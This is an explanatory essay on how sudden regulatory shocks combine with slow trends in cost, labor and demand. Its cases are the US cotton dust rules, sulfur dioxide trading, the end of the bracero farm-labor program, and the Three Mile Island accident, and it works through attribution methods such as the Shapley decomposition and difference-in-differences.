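# How sudden AI rules and incidents combine with slow trends in cost, labor and security

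## Shocks, trends and what it means for them to combine

A government can change an industry in a day by passing a law or issuing an order after an accident. Falling prices, labor shortages and growing security threats also change industries, but over years and without anyone deciding it. Often both affect the same firms at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much of the resulting change the government caused.

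US cotton mills are a small example. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on cotton dust in yarn mills to a fifth of its old level, because the dust causes a lung disease, byssinosis. The agency based its cost estimates on mills mostly adding enclosures and ventilation to their existing machines. But under heavy pressure from foreign competitors, owners were buying faster machines, many of which also gave off less dust. When OSHA (2000) reviewed the rule, it found that byssinosis rates had fallen from 12% to 1%, that the rule had cost a quarter to a half of various earlier estimates, and that productivity had risen. Competition alone would have given owners no particular reason to care about dust, but it probably made the rule much less expensive to follow.

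The dust limit was a regulatory shock, meaning a change, on a specific date, in what firms may do or must pay for. A law, an official order or the official response to an incident can cause one. The inspections and shutdowns that officials order after a plant accident are therefore a shock, but the accident itself is not. A trend is a change that builds up over years without any single decision, such as a fall in prices, a shortage of workers or growing skill among attackers. The distinction is not always clear, since an earlier law can contribute to a trend. An interaction effect is the part of an outcome that appears only when shock and trend are both present.

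### Four ways of combining

In the cotton mills, the shock sped up the trend. A dust limit makes an old machine more expensive to keep, because it now needs a hood and a filter, so replacing it becomes worthwhile sooner. This kind of effect shrinks with time, because the mill might have replaced the machine within ten years anyway. A researcher who measures the rule's effect after two years will therefore get a much larger number than one who measures it after ten.

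When a rule makes a product, machine or supplier more expensive or unavailable, a slow trend sometimes determines which substitute buyers turn to. In 1990 the US Congress set up a system of tradable permits for sulfur dioxide, the gas from coal-burning power plants that causes acid rain. A utility could fit scrubbers, which strip sulfur from the exhaust, or burn coal with less sulfur in it. Railroad deregulation had meanwhile lowered freight rates. According to Choices (2005), an economics magazine, Midwestern utilities used the cheaper rail service to bring in low-sulfur coal from Wyoming, which they could not have done under a rule that required scrubbers. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2013) counts the earlier deregulation as a substantial and unanticipated source of the program's low cost. Resources' *Regulating in the Dark* goes further, arguing that Wyoming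 coal was cheaper for many plants anyway, so the rail reform would probably have brought large environmental benefits without any sulfur program. If so, rail deregulation deserves some of the credit usually given to the permits.

For small firms, the most important case is a fixed compliance cost that they could bear until their margins shrank. This is the cost of obeying a rule, and it does not depend on how much a firm produces or uses. A hypothetical power plant earns $12 million a year above its running costs. A new rule that costs it $5 million a year would leave it with $7 million, so it would stay open. Cheaper competitors alone would cut its earnings to $4 million, and it would still stay open. With both, it would lose $1 million a year and close. Its owner might blame the rule and its competitors might credit the market, but neither would have closed the plant alone.

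The trend can also make the shock more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each operator of a risky machine has an independent 1% chance per year of an accident serious enough to bring in the government. The chance of at least one such accident in a given year is about 10% with ten operators and about 63% with a hundred, even though the machine is no more dangerous than before. Political scientists have further explanations of why governments act when they do, but this arithmetic alone is a problem for analysts, because "the trend without the shock" may describe a world that was never very likely.

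All four can occur in artificial intelligence (AI), where the trend is often a change in price. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) using large amounts of data. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference, and each answer costs money for chips and electricity. Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of one, and companies usually charge per million tokens. Suppose a company sells a trillion tokens a year at $10 per million, earning $10 million, and a new legal duty costs it $500,000 a year, or 5% of revenue. If the price falls to $1 per million and the company sells no more tokens than before, the same duty takes 50% of revenue. In practice, lower prices tend to increase use, so the duty's share of revenue depends on how fast use grows compared with how fast the price falls.

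An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can run it on their own computers. It is an obvious substitute when a rule makes a company's closed model more expensive or takes it off the market. How good a substitute it is depends on how far it lags behind the leading closed models. In November 2025, the International AI Safety Report (2025) estimated that gap at less than a year.

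### A hundred firms

The numbers in the following measure are invented. For an industry of 100 firms, a new rule and a trend, we count how many firms close within five years in each of four situations.

| Firms that close, out of 100 | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Without the trend | 2 | 5 |
| With the trend | 10 | 40 |

Two firms would have closed whatever happened. The rule alone adds 3 closures and the trend alone adds 8, so if the two simply added up, 13 firms would close. In fact 40 do. The interaction effect is the difference, 27, and the usual way to write it is

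40 − 5 − 10 + 2 = 27.

The 2 comes back in at the end because subtracting both the 5 and the 10 removes those two firms twice.

The size of the excess depends on whether the separate effects are added, as here, or multiplied. The rule alone makes closure 2.5 times as common and the trend alone makes it 5 times as common, so multiplying predicts 2 × 2.5 × 5 = 25 closures and leaves an excess of 15. Epidemiologists have the same choice when they study two causes of one disease. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guideline for writing up such studies, pairs multiplying with relative risks and adding with differences in risk. The two methods can disagree about whether there is any interaction. If exactly 25 firms had closed, multiplying would give no interaction and adding would give an interaction of 12. Adding seems the better choice for closed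 plants and lost jobs, since the question is how many there are.

### The share due to the rule

People usually ask how much of the damage or benefit was due to the rule, rather than how large the interaction effect was. The total effect here is 38 closures (40 less the 2 that would have happened anyway), and the rule's share of them depends on the order in which the causes are counted.

The rule's share of the 38 additional closures depends on which cause is added first. Starting with neither cause, adding the rule raises closures from 2 to 5, so the rule accounts for 3 of the 38, or 8%. If the trend is added first, closures rise from 2 to 10, and the rule then raises them from 10 to 40, so it accounts for 30, or 79%. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the 27 closures that result from the combination are credited to whichever cause is added second.

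| Closures due to | Counted first | Counted second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | 3 (8%) | 30 (79%) | 16.5 (43%) |
| The trend | 8 (21%) | 35 (92%) | 21.5 (57%) |

An industry association could truthfully say that 79% of the closures would not have happened without the rule, and the agency could truthfully reply that 92% would not have happened without the trend. Those shares add up to 171%. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, an article on shift work, gives a milder example from epidemiology. Two exposures that separately account for 16.7% and 37.5% of cancer cases together account for 44.5%, less than their sum of 54.2%, even though no worker in the example has both.

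The last column of the table shows the standard fix. A decomposition divides an observed change into shares due to different causes, and the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks decomposition averages each cause's contribution over every possible order of adding the causes. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the only method with four properties: the shares add up to the total, the order makes no difference, a cause that never changes anything gets zero, and the shares scale with the outcome. With two causes, each gets its solo effect plus half of the interaction, so the rule gets 3 + 13.5 = 16.5.

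Averaging also helps when either cause would have been enough alone. *Shapley values* (Sempere 2019) uses the example of Newton and Leibniz, who both invented calculus. If either man were removed, the world would still have calculus, so that test gives neither any credit, while averaging gives each half. The equivalent among the hundred firms would be 40 closures with the rule alone, 40 with the trend alone and 40 with both, which makes the interaction effect −38. A rule that arrives after a trend has already caused the closures produces numbers like these. The rule can appear to add no closures if the trend is counted first, or 38 if the rule is counted first.

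Still, the 43% share, which is based on the rule's average effect of 16.5, is a convention for dividing credit and the wrong number for most decisions. A legislator deciding whether to repeal the rule while the trend continues needs the rule's effect with the trend, which is 30. Someone who wants to copy the rule in a country where the trend has not arrived needs its effect without the trend, which is 3.

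How much the order matters varies from case to case. *The Effects of Fuel Prices, Environmental Regulations, and Other Factors* (Coglianese, Gerarden and Stock, 2018) attributes 92% of the fall in US coal production between 2008 and 2016 to cheaper natural gas and 6% to environmental rules. Changing the order of the causes made a negligible difference because the model was nearly linear. The baseline mattered more. Houser, Bordoff and Marsters had attributed only 49% of the decline in domestic coal use to cheap gas and 26% to lower-than-expected demand, but they measured the decline against a 2006 government forecast that did not include a recession.

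Choosing either starting point means choosing a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the shock or without the trend. Once a rule and a trend have both arrived, three of the four numbers in the first table are counterfactuals, and nobody can observe them.

Difference-in-differences is one of the main ways to estimate them. It compares the change over time in a group that a rule affects with the change in a group that it affects less or not at all. If closures go from 2 to 40 among firms that the rule covers, and from 2 to 10 among similar firms outside it, the estimate is 38 − 8 = 30. This is the rule's effect when the trend is already there. The method does not estimate the effect of 3 that the rule has without the trend. It also assumes that both groups face the same trend, which researchers can make plausible but cannot prove.

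Coglianese and colleagues used the method on a 2011 federal limit on mercury from power plants. Between early 2011 and early 2012, owners added 7.2 gigawatts to the coal capacity they planned to close in 2015, the year the limit took effect. Planned closures for 2014 rose too, though the rule gave owners no reason to close early. The researchers compared 2015 with the other years, adjusted for gas price forecasts, and estimated that the rule accounted for 5.2 of the 7.2 gigawatts and that owners would have planned to close the other 2.0 anyway. The standard error on the 5.2 estimate is 3.4, so the true effect could be twice as large or close to zero.

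### Two half-models

An analyst would need forecasts for all four cells of the first table to calculate the 27 in advance. The documents governments usually publish cover fewer. Before issuing a major rule, an agency normally writes an impact assessment, which estimates the rule's costs and benefits, but its economists tend to assume current machines and prices. Trend forecasters let prices and technology change but assume the law stays the same.

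Cost estimates that assume technology will not change tend to be too high. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared advance estimates with later assessments for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The advance estimate of total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for 6. Unanticipated innovation seems to have been an important reason for overestimates of cost per unit, especially for rules that work through prices or permits (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000, the published version). Agencies also misjudged how much pollution a rule would remove, partly because firms did not fully comply, and in those cases the estimated benefits may have been too high as well. OSHA has a reason to assume fixed technology, because it has to convince courts that an industry can meet a standard, and an estimate based on equipment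 already on sale is easier to defend.

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, is unusually open about holding laws fixed in its main projection. The main case in its *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), a set of projections to 2050, assumes the laws and regulations of December 2025 throughout. EIA used to call this the Reference case and now calls it the Counterfactual Baseline, an "experimental control". The baseline keeps the 2024 carbon dioxide limits on power plants, even though the Environmental Protection Agency proposed repealing them in June 2025. EIA (2026) warns readers not to treat the baseline as the most likely case, and its *AEO2026 Release Presentation* (2026) adds that the cases with different laws are not a judgment on how likely such changes are.

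EIA's review of its own record shows the errors that come from assuming laws will not change. Its main case typically overestimated how much energy the economy uses per dollar of output, because new laws kept reducing that amount. The main case also underestimated renewable energy. It assumed that tax credits for wind and solar power would expire on schedule, but Congress extended them several times.

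EIA does vary the law in separate cases, but it is hard to change the law by itself. To remove the newest vehicle emission standards, for example, the modelers also had to change their assumptions about how quickly carmakers introduce electric models and how fast charging stations spread. Of the outlook's eleven cases, some change the cost of clean technology, the supply of oil and gas, economic growth or the demand for electricity. Three change the law, one of them by combining the other two. None pairs a change in the law with a different path for costs or demand. Forecasters do have methods for running a rule and a trend together, but none of the eleven cases corresponds to the cell of the table where 40 firms close.

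## The end of the Mexican farm worker program in 1964 and the harvesting machine

Between 1942 and 1964, agreements with Mexico let US farmers hire seasonal Mexican workers through the bracero program, named after the Spanish word for a manual laborer. At its height in the 1950s, almost half a million braceros came each year, usually for six weeks to six months. In March 1962 the Kennedy administration raised the wage that farmers had to pay them, and Congress let the law behind the program expire on December 31, 1964. About 180,000 braceros came that year, less than half the number at the program's height.

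The government ended the program mainly to raise the wages of US farm workers and find more work for them. President Kennedy had said that the program clearly harmed both their wages and their employment. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) reviewed his evidence, which came mostly from a commission that the Secretary of Labor set up in 1959. The commission's members collected anecdotes about employers who underpaid braceros, but did not use the farm wage data that the Department of Agriculture had gathered for years.

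A few economists expected the wage gain to disappear. Lamar Jones and James Christian predicted in 1965 that farmers would turn to machines, leaving any effect on wages "almost completely nullified". William Martin, an agricultural economist, argued in 1966 that farmers were already replacing workers with equipment so quickly that US farm workers would get no lasting benefit.

Both predictions came after the program had ended, too late to influence Congress, and few people in government paid attention to them. This was probably partly because the opposite view looked like common sense. In 1961 a sociologist had told Congress that extending the program was like "repealing the law of gravity", because more workers must mean lower wages. The Labor Department also seemed to have proof. In 1966 Secretary of Labor Willard Wirtz reported that ending the program had improved pay and created tens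 of thousands of jobs for Americans. Farm wages had risen nationally in 1965, and the number of domestic seasonal workers had risen in California, Michigan and Texas. But Wirtz did not check whether the same thing had happened in states that never had braceros. The necessary numbers were in government publications, but nobody put them together for about fifty years.

### Which crops had a machine

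The slow trend in this case is the arrival of farm machines, which had reached some crops but not others by 1964. Tomato picking employed more braceros than any other task. A tomato harvester that roughly doubled the amount one worker could harvest had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few growers bought one in the first several years.

Cotton was much further along. Inventors had working cotton pickers in the 1920s, but most farmers could not use them until breeders produced plants whose bolls opened more evenly, chemical weedkillers kept trash out of the cotton, and gins could handle what the machines picked. Machines harvested 8% of upland cotton in 1950 and 78% in 1964. Sugar beet farmers had mechanized the harvest by the early 1950s but still needed hand labor for thinning and weeding. About 40% of farms did that work by machine when the program ended. Growers of asparagus, strawberries,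 lettuce, celery, cucumbers, citrus and melons had no comparable machine.

Votes in Congress suggest that the trend toward mechanization did not help cause the shock of the program's end. Growers who expected machines to replace braceros soon might have stopped lobbying for the program, but support fell sharply in 1963 only among members from states that did not rely on it. Members from the states that used the most braceros supported it to the end.

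### How large a wage rise to expect

Clemens and colleagues turned the 1965 and 1966 predictions into a model. Farmers can grow a crop in an old way that needs many workers per acre or a newer way that needs fewer, and for a range of workforce sizes it is most profitable to use both. An example with invented numbers shows why wages need not rise when workers leave. An area has 100 equal fields and 800 workers. Picking a field takes 10 workers by hand and 5 with a machine, so the farmers pick 60 fields by hand and 40 by machine. The government then removes 30% of the workers. The remaining 560 are enough to pick 12 fields by hand and 88 by machine. Each hand-picked field still has 10 workers, and each worker still adds as much to the harvest, so farmers have no reason to pay more. The wage starts to rise only when fewer than 500 workers are left and every field already has a machine.

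The example assumes that farmers can get any number of machines at the same price. Where no machine exists, the wage does rise in the model, but only until growers do better by planting something else or leaving the land idle.

The researchers also worked out the wage rise if farmers could not adjust at all. It depends on the shares of farm income that go to capital (54%), to labor (39%) and to land and materials (7%), and on how easily farmers can substitute one for another, which economists measure with a number called the elasticity of substitution, here 1.6. The percentage rise in wages for each 1% of the workforce that leaves is then

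(0.54 × 0.39/0.46 + 0.07/0.46) ÷ 1.6 = 0.38,

or about 0.4. In a typical state that relied heavily on braceros, they made up 30% of seasonal workers, so wages should have risen by about 12%. If farmers could buy more of their existing kind of equipment but could not switch to new kinds or change crops, the first term in the brackets drops out and the rise is about 3%. Many older estimates of farmers' demand for labor would give larger numbers.

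### Wages and jobs after 1964

To test these predictions, the researchers needed to know how many braceros each state had, which no existing source listed for most states. They collected monthly counts of seasonal farm workers from government archives in Washington and the Eisenhower and Truman presidential libraries. They measured a state's exposure as the average Mexican share of its hired seasonal farm workers over the months of 1955, well before the program ended.

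They then used difference-in-differences, but compared 46 states with different degrees of exposure instead of a covered group with an uncovered one. They estimated whether wages grew more in the more exposed states after the program ended, controlling for permanent differences between states and nationwide changes in each quarter.

Wages did not rise faster where the braceros had been. According to *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers* (2017), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, average wages rose about 14% between 1964 and 1969 both in the six states where braceros had been more than a fifth of seasonal workers and in the 17 states with smaller shares. They rose about 21% in the 23 states with no braceros. For a state that lost 30% of its seasonal workers, the central regression estimate is that hourly wages were 2.5% lower than they would otherwise have been,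 with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% lower to about 1% higher. This interval rules out both the 12% and the 3% rise.

The evidence on jobs is much weaker. The same calculation gives a central estimate of 9% fewer US seasonal farm workers, but the interval runs from about a third fewer to nearly a quarter more. The published version (2018) describes its result as a failure to reject zero effect, which for employment leaves room for a considerable gain or loss.

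In *A Reproducibility Assessment of "Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy"*, Collins, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main results from the original data and code. They also changed the base year for exposure, tried a newer estimator and handled missing employment data differently, and found no compelling reason to doubt the findings. But they noted that the wide confidence intervals make it difficult to say the effect was precisely zero.

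Kaestner (2020), in *Revisiting the Bracero Guest Worker Reforms*, went further and argued that the data were too poor for the method to detect an effect reliably, making the conclusion "tentative at best". Poor data on where braceros worked would tend to push the estimates toward zero, and the confidence interval would not reflect that bias. But such errors would not normally turn a wage rise into a small fall, and most of the wage estimates are slightly negative.

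Kaestner also suggested that illegal migrants might have replaced the braceros. This is a serious objection because the government's count of seasonal workers left out anyone who had entered illegally. Clemens and colleagues replied that no such wave of migration happened in 1965 and that Kaestner had not reanalyzed their public data. The records mostly support them. Mexican officials counted 179,298 braceros leaving for the United States in 1964 and 179,535 coming back. US border agents caught barely more Mexicans in the next few years than before, although the Border Patrol had slightly more staff.

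### Output with and without a machine

California growers bought tomato harvesters rapidly as soon as the program ended. Ohio, the only other state with yearly figures, had never had more than 74 braceros in a month, and its growers' purchases showed no comparable jump. The comparison covers only two states, whose farms differ in more than their use of braceros, but it gives some idea of how slowly the harvester might have spread in California if the braceros had stayed.

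Clemens and colleagues also compared output across states for nine crops, and the results mostly match the availability of machines. In states that had relied on braceros, tomato and cotton production fell modestly and briefly relative to other states. Sugar beet production, where machines were harder to adopt, fell further and for longer. Output of asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery and pickling cucumbers fell a lot and stayed low. Citrus is harder to interpret because its relative decline began after 1962.

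These results fill in, at least roughly, the four situations in the earlier table of a hundred firms.

| | If the braceros had stayed | After the braceros left |
|---|---|---|
| Machine available | Slow adoption, as with tomatoes in Ohio | Rapid adoption and a short dip in output, as with tomatoes in California |
| No machine | Growers keep picking by hand | A large and lasting fall in output, as with lettuce |

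The rapid switch to tomato harvesters needed both the end of the program and a machine that growers could already buy. Cotton belongs in the same category, but cotton growers had mostly switched to machines by 1964, so the end of the program could have much less effect.

The table covers output and machines but not wages, because the wage data are state averages for all farm work and could hide a large rise in one crop. Donald Wise, an economist who studied Californian agriculture, estimated such a rise for winter melons, which had no harvesting machine. Working Immigrants' *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017) gives his estimates as a 67% increase in wages, a 23% fall in output and two and a half times as many domestic workers. Clemens and colleagues object that Wise simulated what would happen without braceros and did not measure what did happen. That is a good reason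 not to use the 67% as evidence, but it does not show that melon pickers' wages stayed flat.

The table's division between crops with and without a machine also changed over time. Pickling cucumbers were on the list without a machine, and J.D. Mason found that Michigan growers planted fewer of them in 1965 and 1966. Acreage then increased as growers adopted a mechanical pickle harvester.

Falling output helps explain why wages did not rise, since growers who plant less lettuce need fewer people to pick it. Martin and the others were therefore right about wages, but machines were only part of the reason. The researchers describe their evidence for the mechanism as suggestive.

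### Whether the shock produced new machines

The tomato harvester existed before the program ended, so its spread shows farmers adopting an invention, not creating one. Economists have long disagreed about whether a shortage of workers also leads to more invention. The idea that it does goes back to John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that when labor becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. This idea, called induced innovation, is also at issue in the debate over whether US limits on chip exports pushed Chinese companies to find cheaper ways of training AI.

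The opposing argument is that fewer workers means a smaller market for the tools they use. San (2020), in an early draft of *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, modeled both arguments and found that the effect of a worker shortage on invention depends on the kind of technology. A fertilizer makes each worker more productive, so it earns its inventor more when there are many workers. A tomato harvester replaces workers, so the most its inventor can charge depends on the wages it saves. A shortage of workers should therefore lead to more inventions like the harvester and fewer like the fertilizer.

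San tested this with 2,563 US patents for harvesting and mowing between 1948 and 1985 that mentioned at least one of 16 crops. A program assigned each patent to the first crop named in its text. In 1964, foreign workers, nearly all of them Mexican, made up between 2% (tobacco) and 55% (lettuce) of a crop's seasonal labor. In the 2021 version, San found that each additional percentage point of foreign labor was associated with about 3.3% more patents a year after the program ended. A crop with a share 16 points higher than another, a typical difference in the sample, would have about 70% more patents, or nearly three extra a year where the average had been four.

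The number of patents rose almost immediately and peaked after three or four years. Inventing a lettuce harvester takes more than a few months, so some of the early patents were probably for machines that inventors had nearly finished, and San writes that the labor shortage may have been a "nudge" for those. But the effect lasted at least 15 years, which suggests that most of the inventions were new. The increase was clearest for harvesting, the most labor-intensive work. It was small for cultivating, and there was no sign of an increase for working the soil.

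The main weakness is that the study covers only sixteen crops, so one or two with unusual histories could affect the result a lot. A different statistical method, which drops the years when a crop had no patents, cuts the effect from 3.3% to 1.5%. Another problem is that growers of some crops might have hired more braceros for reasons connected with later inventions. To address this, San predicted each crop's bracero share from its distance to the Mexican border and the size of the older Mexican population nearby, and found effects from 3.0% to 4.9%.

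If San is right, the end of the program both sped up an existing trend and changed which machines inventors worked on for at least the next fifteen years. A 1964 forecast that took the future of farm technology as given would then have been wrong even if its author had known about every existing machine.

Patents did not make up for the lost workers, at least for farm owners. Lettuce had the highest share of foreign labor, and therefore the largest predicted increase in patents, but its output in the affected states was down years later. San also found that, in states that had used braceros, farmland in the counties that grew the most affected crops lost value relative to other counties and had not recovered by 1982.

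## The Three Mile Island accident and the rising cost of reactors

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water after equipment failed and operators made mistakes, and part of its core melted. The plant's other reactor was undamaged. According to *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024), people living nearby received, on average, less radiation than they normally get from their surroundings in two days. The accident was still the worst in the history of US commercial nuclear power, and many people believe it ended reactor construction in the country.

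In March 1979 President Carter was calling for faster licensing of reactors. In April, after the accident, he said that the country should use nuclear power only "as a last resort". A commission that he appointed wanted to abolish the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. The NRC survived and required builders to keep more detailed records showing that their work met safety rules. Companies then set up quality assurance programs to control how workers tested and used safety equipment. The NRC also began stationing inspectors permanently at plants in this period, according to *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020). After 1979 the NRC issued no permits for new reactors until 2012.

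When the bracero program ended, many growers could turn to a machine, so the trend toward mechanization softened the shock. In the nuclear industry, the trends reinforced the shock. Reactors were getting more expensive and utilities needed fewer of them, so it is much harder to tell how much the official response to the accident added to the effect of those trends.

### Costs and demand before the accident

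The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, published in 1986, covers 75 reactors that utilities began building between 1966 and 1977. The costs below are averages in 1982 dollars per kilowatt of capacity. They leave out interest and price rises during construction, so they cover only the land, labor, materials and equipment that went into each plant.

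| Construction began | Reactors | Cost expected at the start | Final cost | Months expected | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $298 | $623 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $361 | $1,062 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $404 | $1,407 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $594 | $1,891 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $615 | $2,346 | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $794 | $2,132 | 74 | 112 |

Reactors in the first group cost about twice what their owners had expected, and those in the second cost almost three times as much as expected. The average reactor in the second group took 107 months to build, so it was finished in 1977 or 1978. Some of the 26 were probably still under construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979, but the accident cannot explain most of the 70% rise in final cost between the two groups.

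The later rows are weaker evidence of a trend, because most of those reactors were still under construction in 1979 and their final costs include whatever the accident added. Utilities made their initial cost estimates before the accident, and those estimates doubled between 1966–67 and 1974–75.

Regulation was part of this trend. Federal quality standards became more specific during the 1970s, down to how workers placed concrete and tested steel reinforcement. The Energy Information Administration found that, other things equal, costs were about 9% higher for each year later that construction began. It attributed the increase to the rules in force when construction began, partly offset by what the industry had learned from experience.

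Demand changed more abruptly. US electricity use grew by about 7% a year from 1960 to the early 1970s, but by only about 3% a year from the late 1970s, after the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979. Over the ten years it takes to build a plant, a utility with a peak demand of 10 gigawatts would expect its needs to grow to almost 20 gigawatts at 7% a year, but only to about 13.4 gigawatts at 3%. At the slower rate, it would have to add roughly a third as much capacity.

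Utilities aim to have 15–20% more capacity than they need at the peak. This margin jumped to 27% in 1974 and 35% in 1975, then stayed between 30% and 41% until 1984. Utilities began deferring and cancelling reactors in large numbers in 1974. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued 23 construction permits that year, the most in any year, but these were for reactors that utilities had ordered earlier. Utilities placed their last order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

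### Cancellations before and after 1979

Nathan Hultman and Jonathan Koomey argue from this history that the accident gets too much of the blame. Their main figure is that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident (Koomey 2013, *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline*). *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman 2011), an earlier and longer version of the argument, lists other causes, including weak demand, interest rates that peaked at around 20%, builders who started work with as little as a tenth of the design finished, and a 1978 law that let independent companies compete to supply power. Costs also rose in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had no comparable accident.

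They think these other causes together mattered more than the accident in utilities' decisions about ordering new reactors after 1979. This conclusion is narrower than the headline figure might suggest, since they accept that the accident raised costs and caused delays at some plants already under construction.

Because 40% of the cancellations came before the accident in March 1979, the accident can explain at most the other 60%. It may explain less, since utilities with too much capacity would have gone on cancelling reactors anyway.

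Poberejsky and Gex reply that the cancellations before and after the accident differed in kind. Before the accident, utilities mostly cancelled reactors they had not started to build, and abandoned only three under construction. Between 1980 and 1984 they abandoned 32 partly built reactors. Of the 94 reactors under construction at the time of the accident, utilities finished 52 and abandoned 42. Abandoning a half-built reactor usually means writing off a great deal of money, so this is fairly good evidence that something changed around 1979.

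The second oil shock came in the same year as the accident, and interest rates peaked soon afterwards. The Energy Information Administration calculated that the interest rate on reactor loans, after inflation, had been negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. After 1981 it was high. Anyone who compares cancellations before and after 1979 therefore attributes the effects of the oil shock and interest rates to the accident.

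Some of the reactors may have been abandoned only because new rules coincided with slow growth in demand. A utility deciding whether to finish a reactor should ignore the money it has already spent and compare the remaining cost with the value of the finished plant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finishing will cost $1.2 billion, and that the plant will be worth $2 billion if demand grows quickly or $1.4 billion if it grows slowly. The utility finishes the plant in either case. If new rules add $400 million to the remaining cost, it abandons the plant only if demand grows slowly. We cannot tell from the cancellation counts how many of the 32 reactors were in this position.

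### The reactors caught half-built

Building times give some support to the view that the accident mattered. Koomey and Hultman found that the fastest projects begun between 1966 and 1972 took around five years. The shortest building time rose sharply for reactors begun in 1973, peaked for those begun in 1974 and then fell. They suggest that the 1973 and 1974 reactors were just far enough along for new rules to disrupt the work, while builders could change the later ones more easily. If the industry had been getting steadily worse, each year's reactors would have taken longer than the last, so the peak and fall look more like the effect of one event. Koomey and Hultman call the pattern suggestive but not conclusive.

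The averages in the table do not show the same peak, since reactors begun in 1970–71 already took as long as those begun in 1974–75. The apparent improvement in 1976–77 is unreliable because the sample includes only reactors due to operate by the end of 1986, which leaves out the slowest of those begun in the last years. The sample also leaves out cancelled reactors, which probably include some of those that the new rules hurt most.

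Some utilities also chose to slow construction because they had too much capacity. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, pointed out in January 1980 that slower demand growth weakened the case for large projects that take years to finish. Reactors slowed for this reason would count as delayed after the accident even if no rule had changed.

The Energy Information Administration tried but failed to separate the effect of rules that changed during construction from that of poor management. It found that a 1% longer construction time was associated with a 1.2% higher cost, but it treated time as a proxy for factors it could not measure, such as redesign, repeated work and low morale. One of its results suggests that rules were only part of the problem. Utilities that managed construction themselves had costs about 35% lower than those that hired outside managers, although both faced the same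 federal regulator. The two groups may have differed in other ways.

The delays before 1979 also left more reactors exposed to the new rules. Utilities that began reactors in 1970–71 expected to finish in 59 months, or around the end of 1975, and those that began in 1972–73 expected to finish around the middle of 1978. If they had kept to schedule, most of the 19 reactors in these two groups would have been running before the accident. The NRC might still have required changes to them, but not in the middle of construction. The agency's study explains that slow projects are more likely to meet a new rule, which requires redoing finished work and delays them further. This interaction between delays and new rules is probably a large part of the rise in cost, though nobody can calculate its size from averages like those in the table.

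### The reactors that utilities never ordered

Poberejsky and Gex also estimate how many more reactors the United States would have without the accident. They use synthetic control, a method related to difference-in-differences. It builds an artificial United States from a weighted average of other countries, with weights chosen so that its number of reactors matches the real one as closely as possible before 1979. Its later growth is their estimate of what would have happened without the accident. The artificial country has 284 reactors in 2020 and the real United States has 96, so they conclude that the accident left the country with about 200 fewer reactors.

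The comparison shows that rising costs and the oil shocks did not stop construction everywhere, since France, Japan and the Soviet Union kept building. But 200 is almost certainly too high an estimate of the accident's effect.

The main reason for caution is the choice of comparison countries. Belgium, Spain and Sweden also cut back on reactors, but Poberejsky and Gex leave them out because those countries had tightened their own regulation, which would distort the comparison. This is reasonable, but it means that the artificial United States consists of countries that did not stop. If Spain or Sweden stopped partly because of costs and weak demand, leaving them out removes evidence that the United States might have stopped for the same reasons.

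The match before 1979 is also weaker than it looks. From 1970 to 1980, the United States went from 78 reactors to 119, while its artificial counterpart went from 49 to 116. The real country added 41 reactors and the artificial one added 67, so the United States was already adding reactors more slowly. The artificial country added 83 more in the 1980s, when real US utilities had far more capacity than they needed.

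Poberejsky and Gex argue that a sudden loss of demand cannot explain the halt, because 94 reactors were under construction in 1979 and many of them later received operating licenses. Yet utilities had ordered most of those reactors when they still expected 7% growth. The lack of new permits after 1979 is also weak evidence against a loss of demand, since a utility that orders no reactor has no reason to apply for a permit.

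Their larger claim is that, without the accident, reactors would be about three times as powerful and nuclear power would supply about 94% of US electricity. This claim depends on patents for obtaining energy from radioactive sources, which fell from about 250 a year to around 30 in 1980. However, patents for nuclear reactors and nuclear power plants are counted separately, and neither category had a comparable fall. San's study of harvesting machines measured patents for the machines themselves, so it is better evidence that a shock can change what people invent.

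### Safety rules and lost productivity

Eash-Gates and colleagues broke reactor costs into parts to see why they rose. They began with a single Westinghouse design between 1976 and 1987, so that a change of reactor model could not explain the increase. About 72% of the increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than from the plant's physical components. The last update of the federal database that supplied these figures, in 1988, listed several causes, including the growing number of safety rules, repeated design changes in response, work that had to be redone and low morale.

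The researchers also measured productivity, meaning how much steel or concrete workers installed per hour. Between 1976 and 1987 it fell by about 40% for steel and 50% for concrete, with a very sharp drop between 1979 and 1980. Productivity in construction as a whole fell by only about 14% over the period they studied. The timing of the sharp drop is some of the best evidence that the response to the accident changed what happened on building sites. But workers surveyed at six plants also described problems that had little to do with safety, and attributed 27% of their unproductive time to missing materials and tools.

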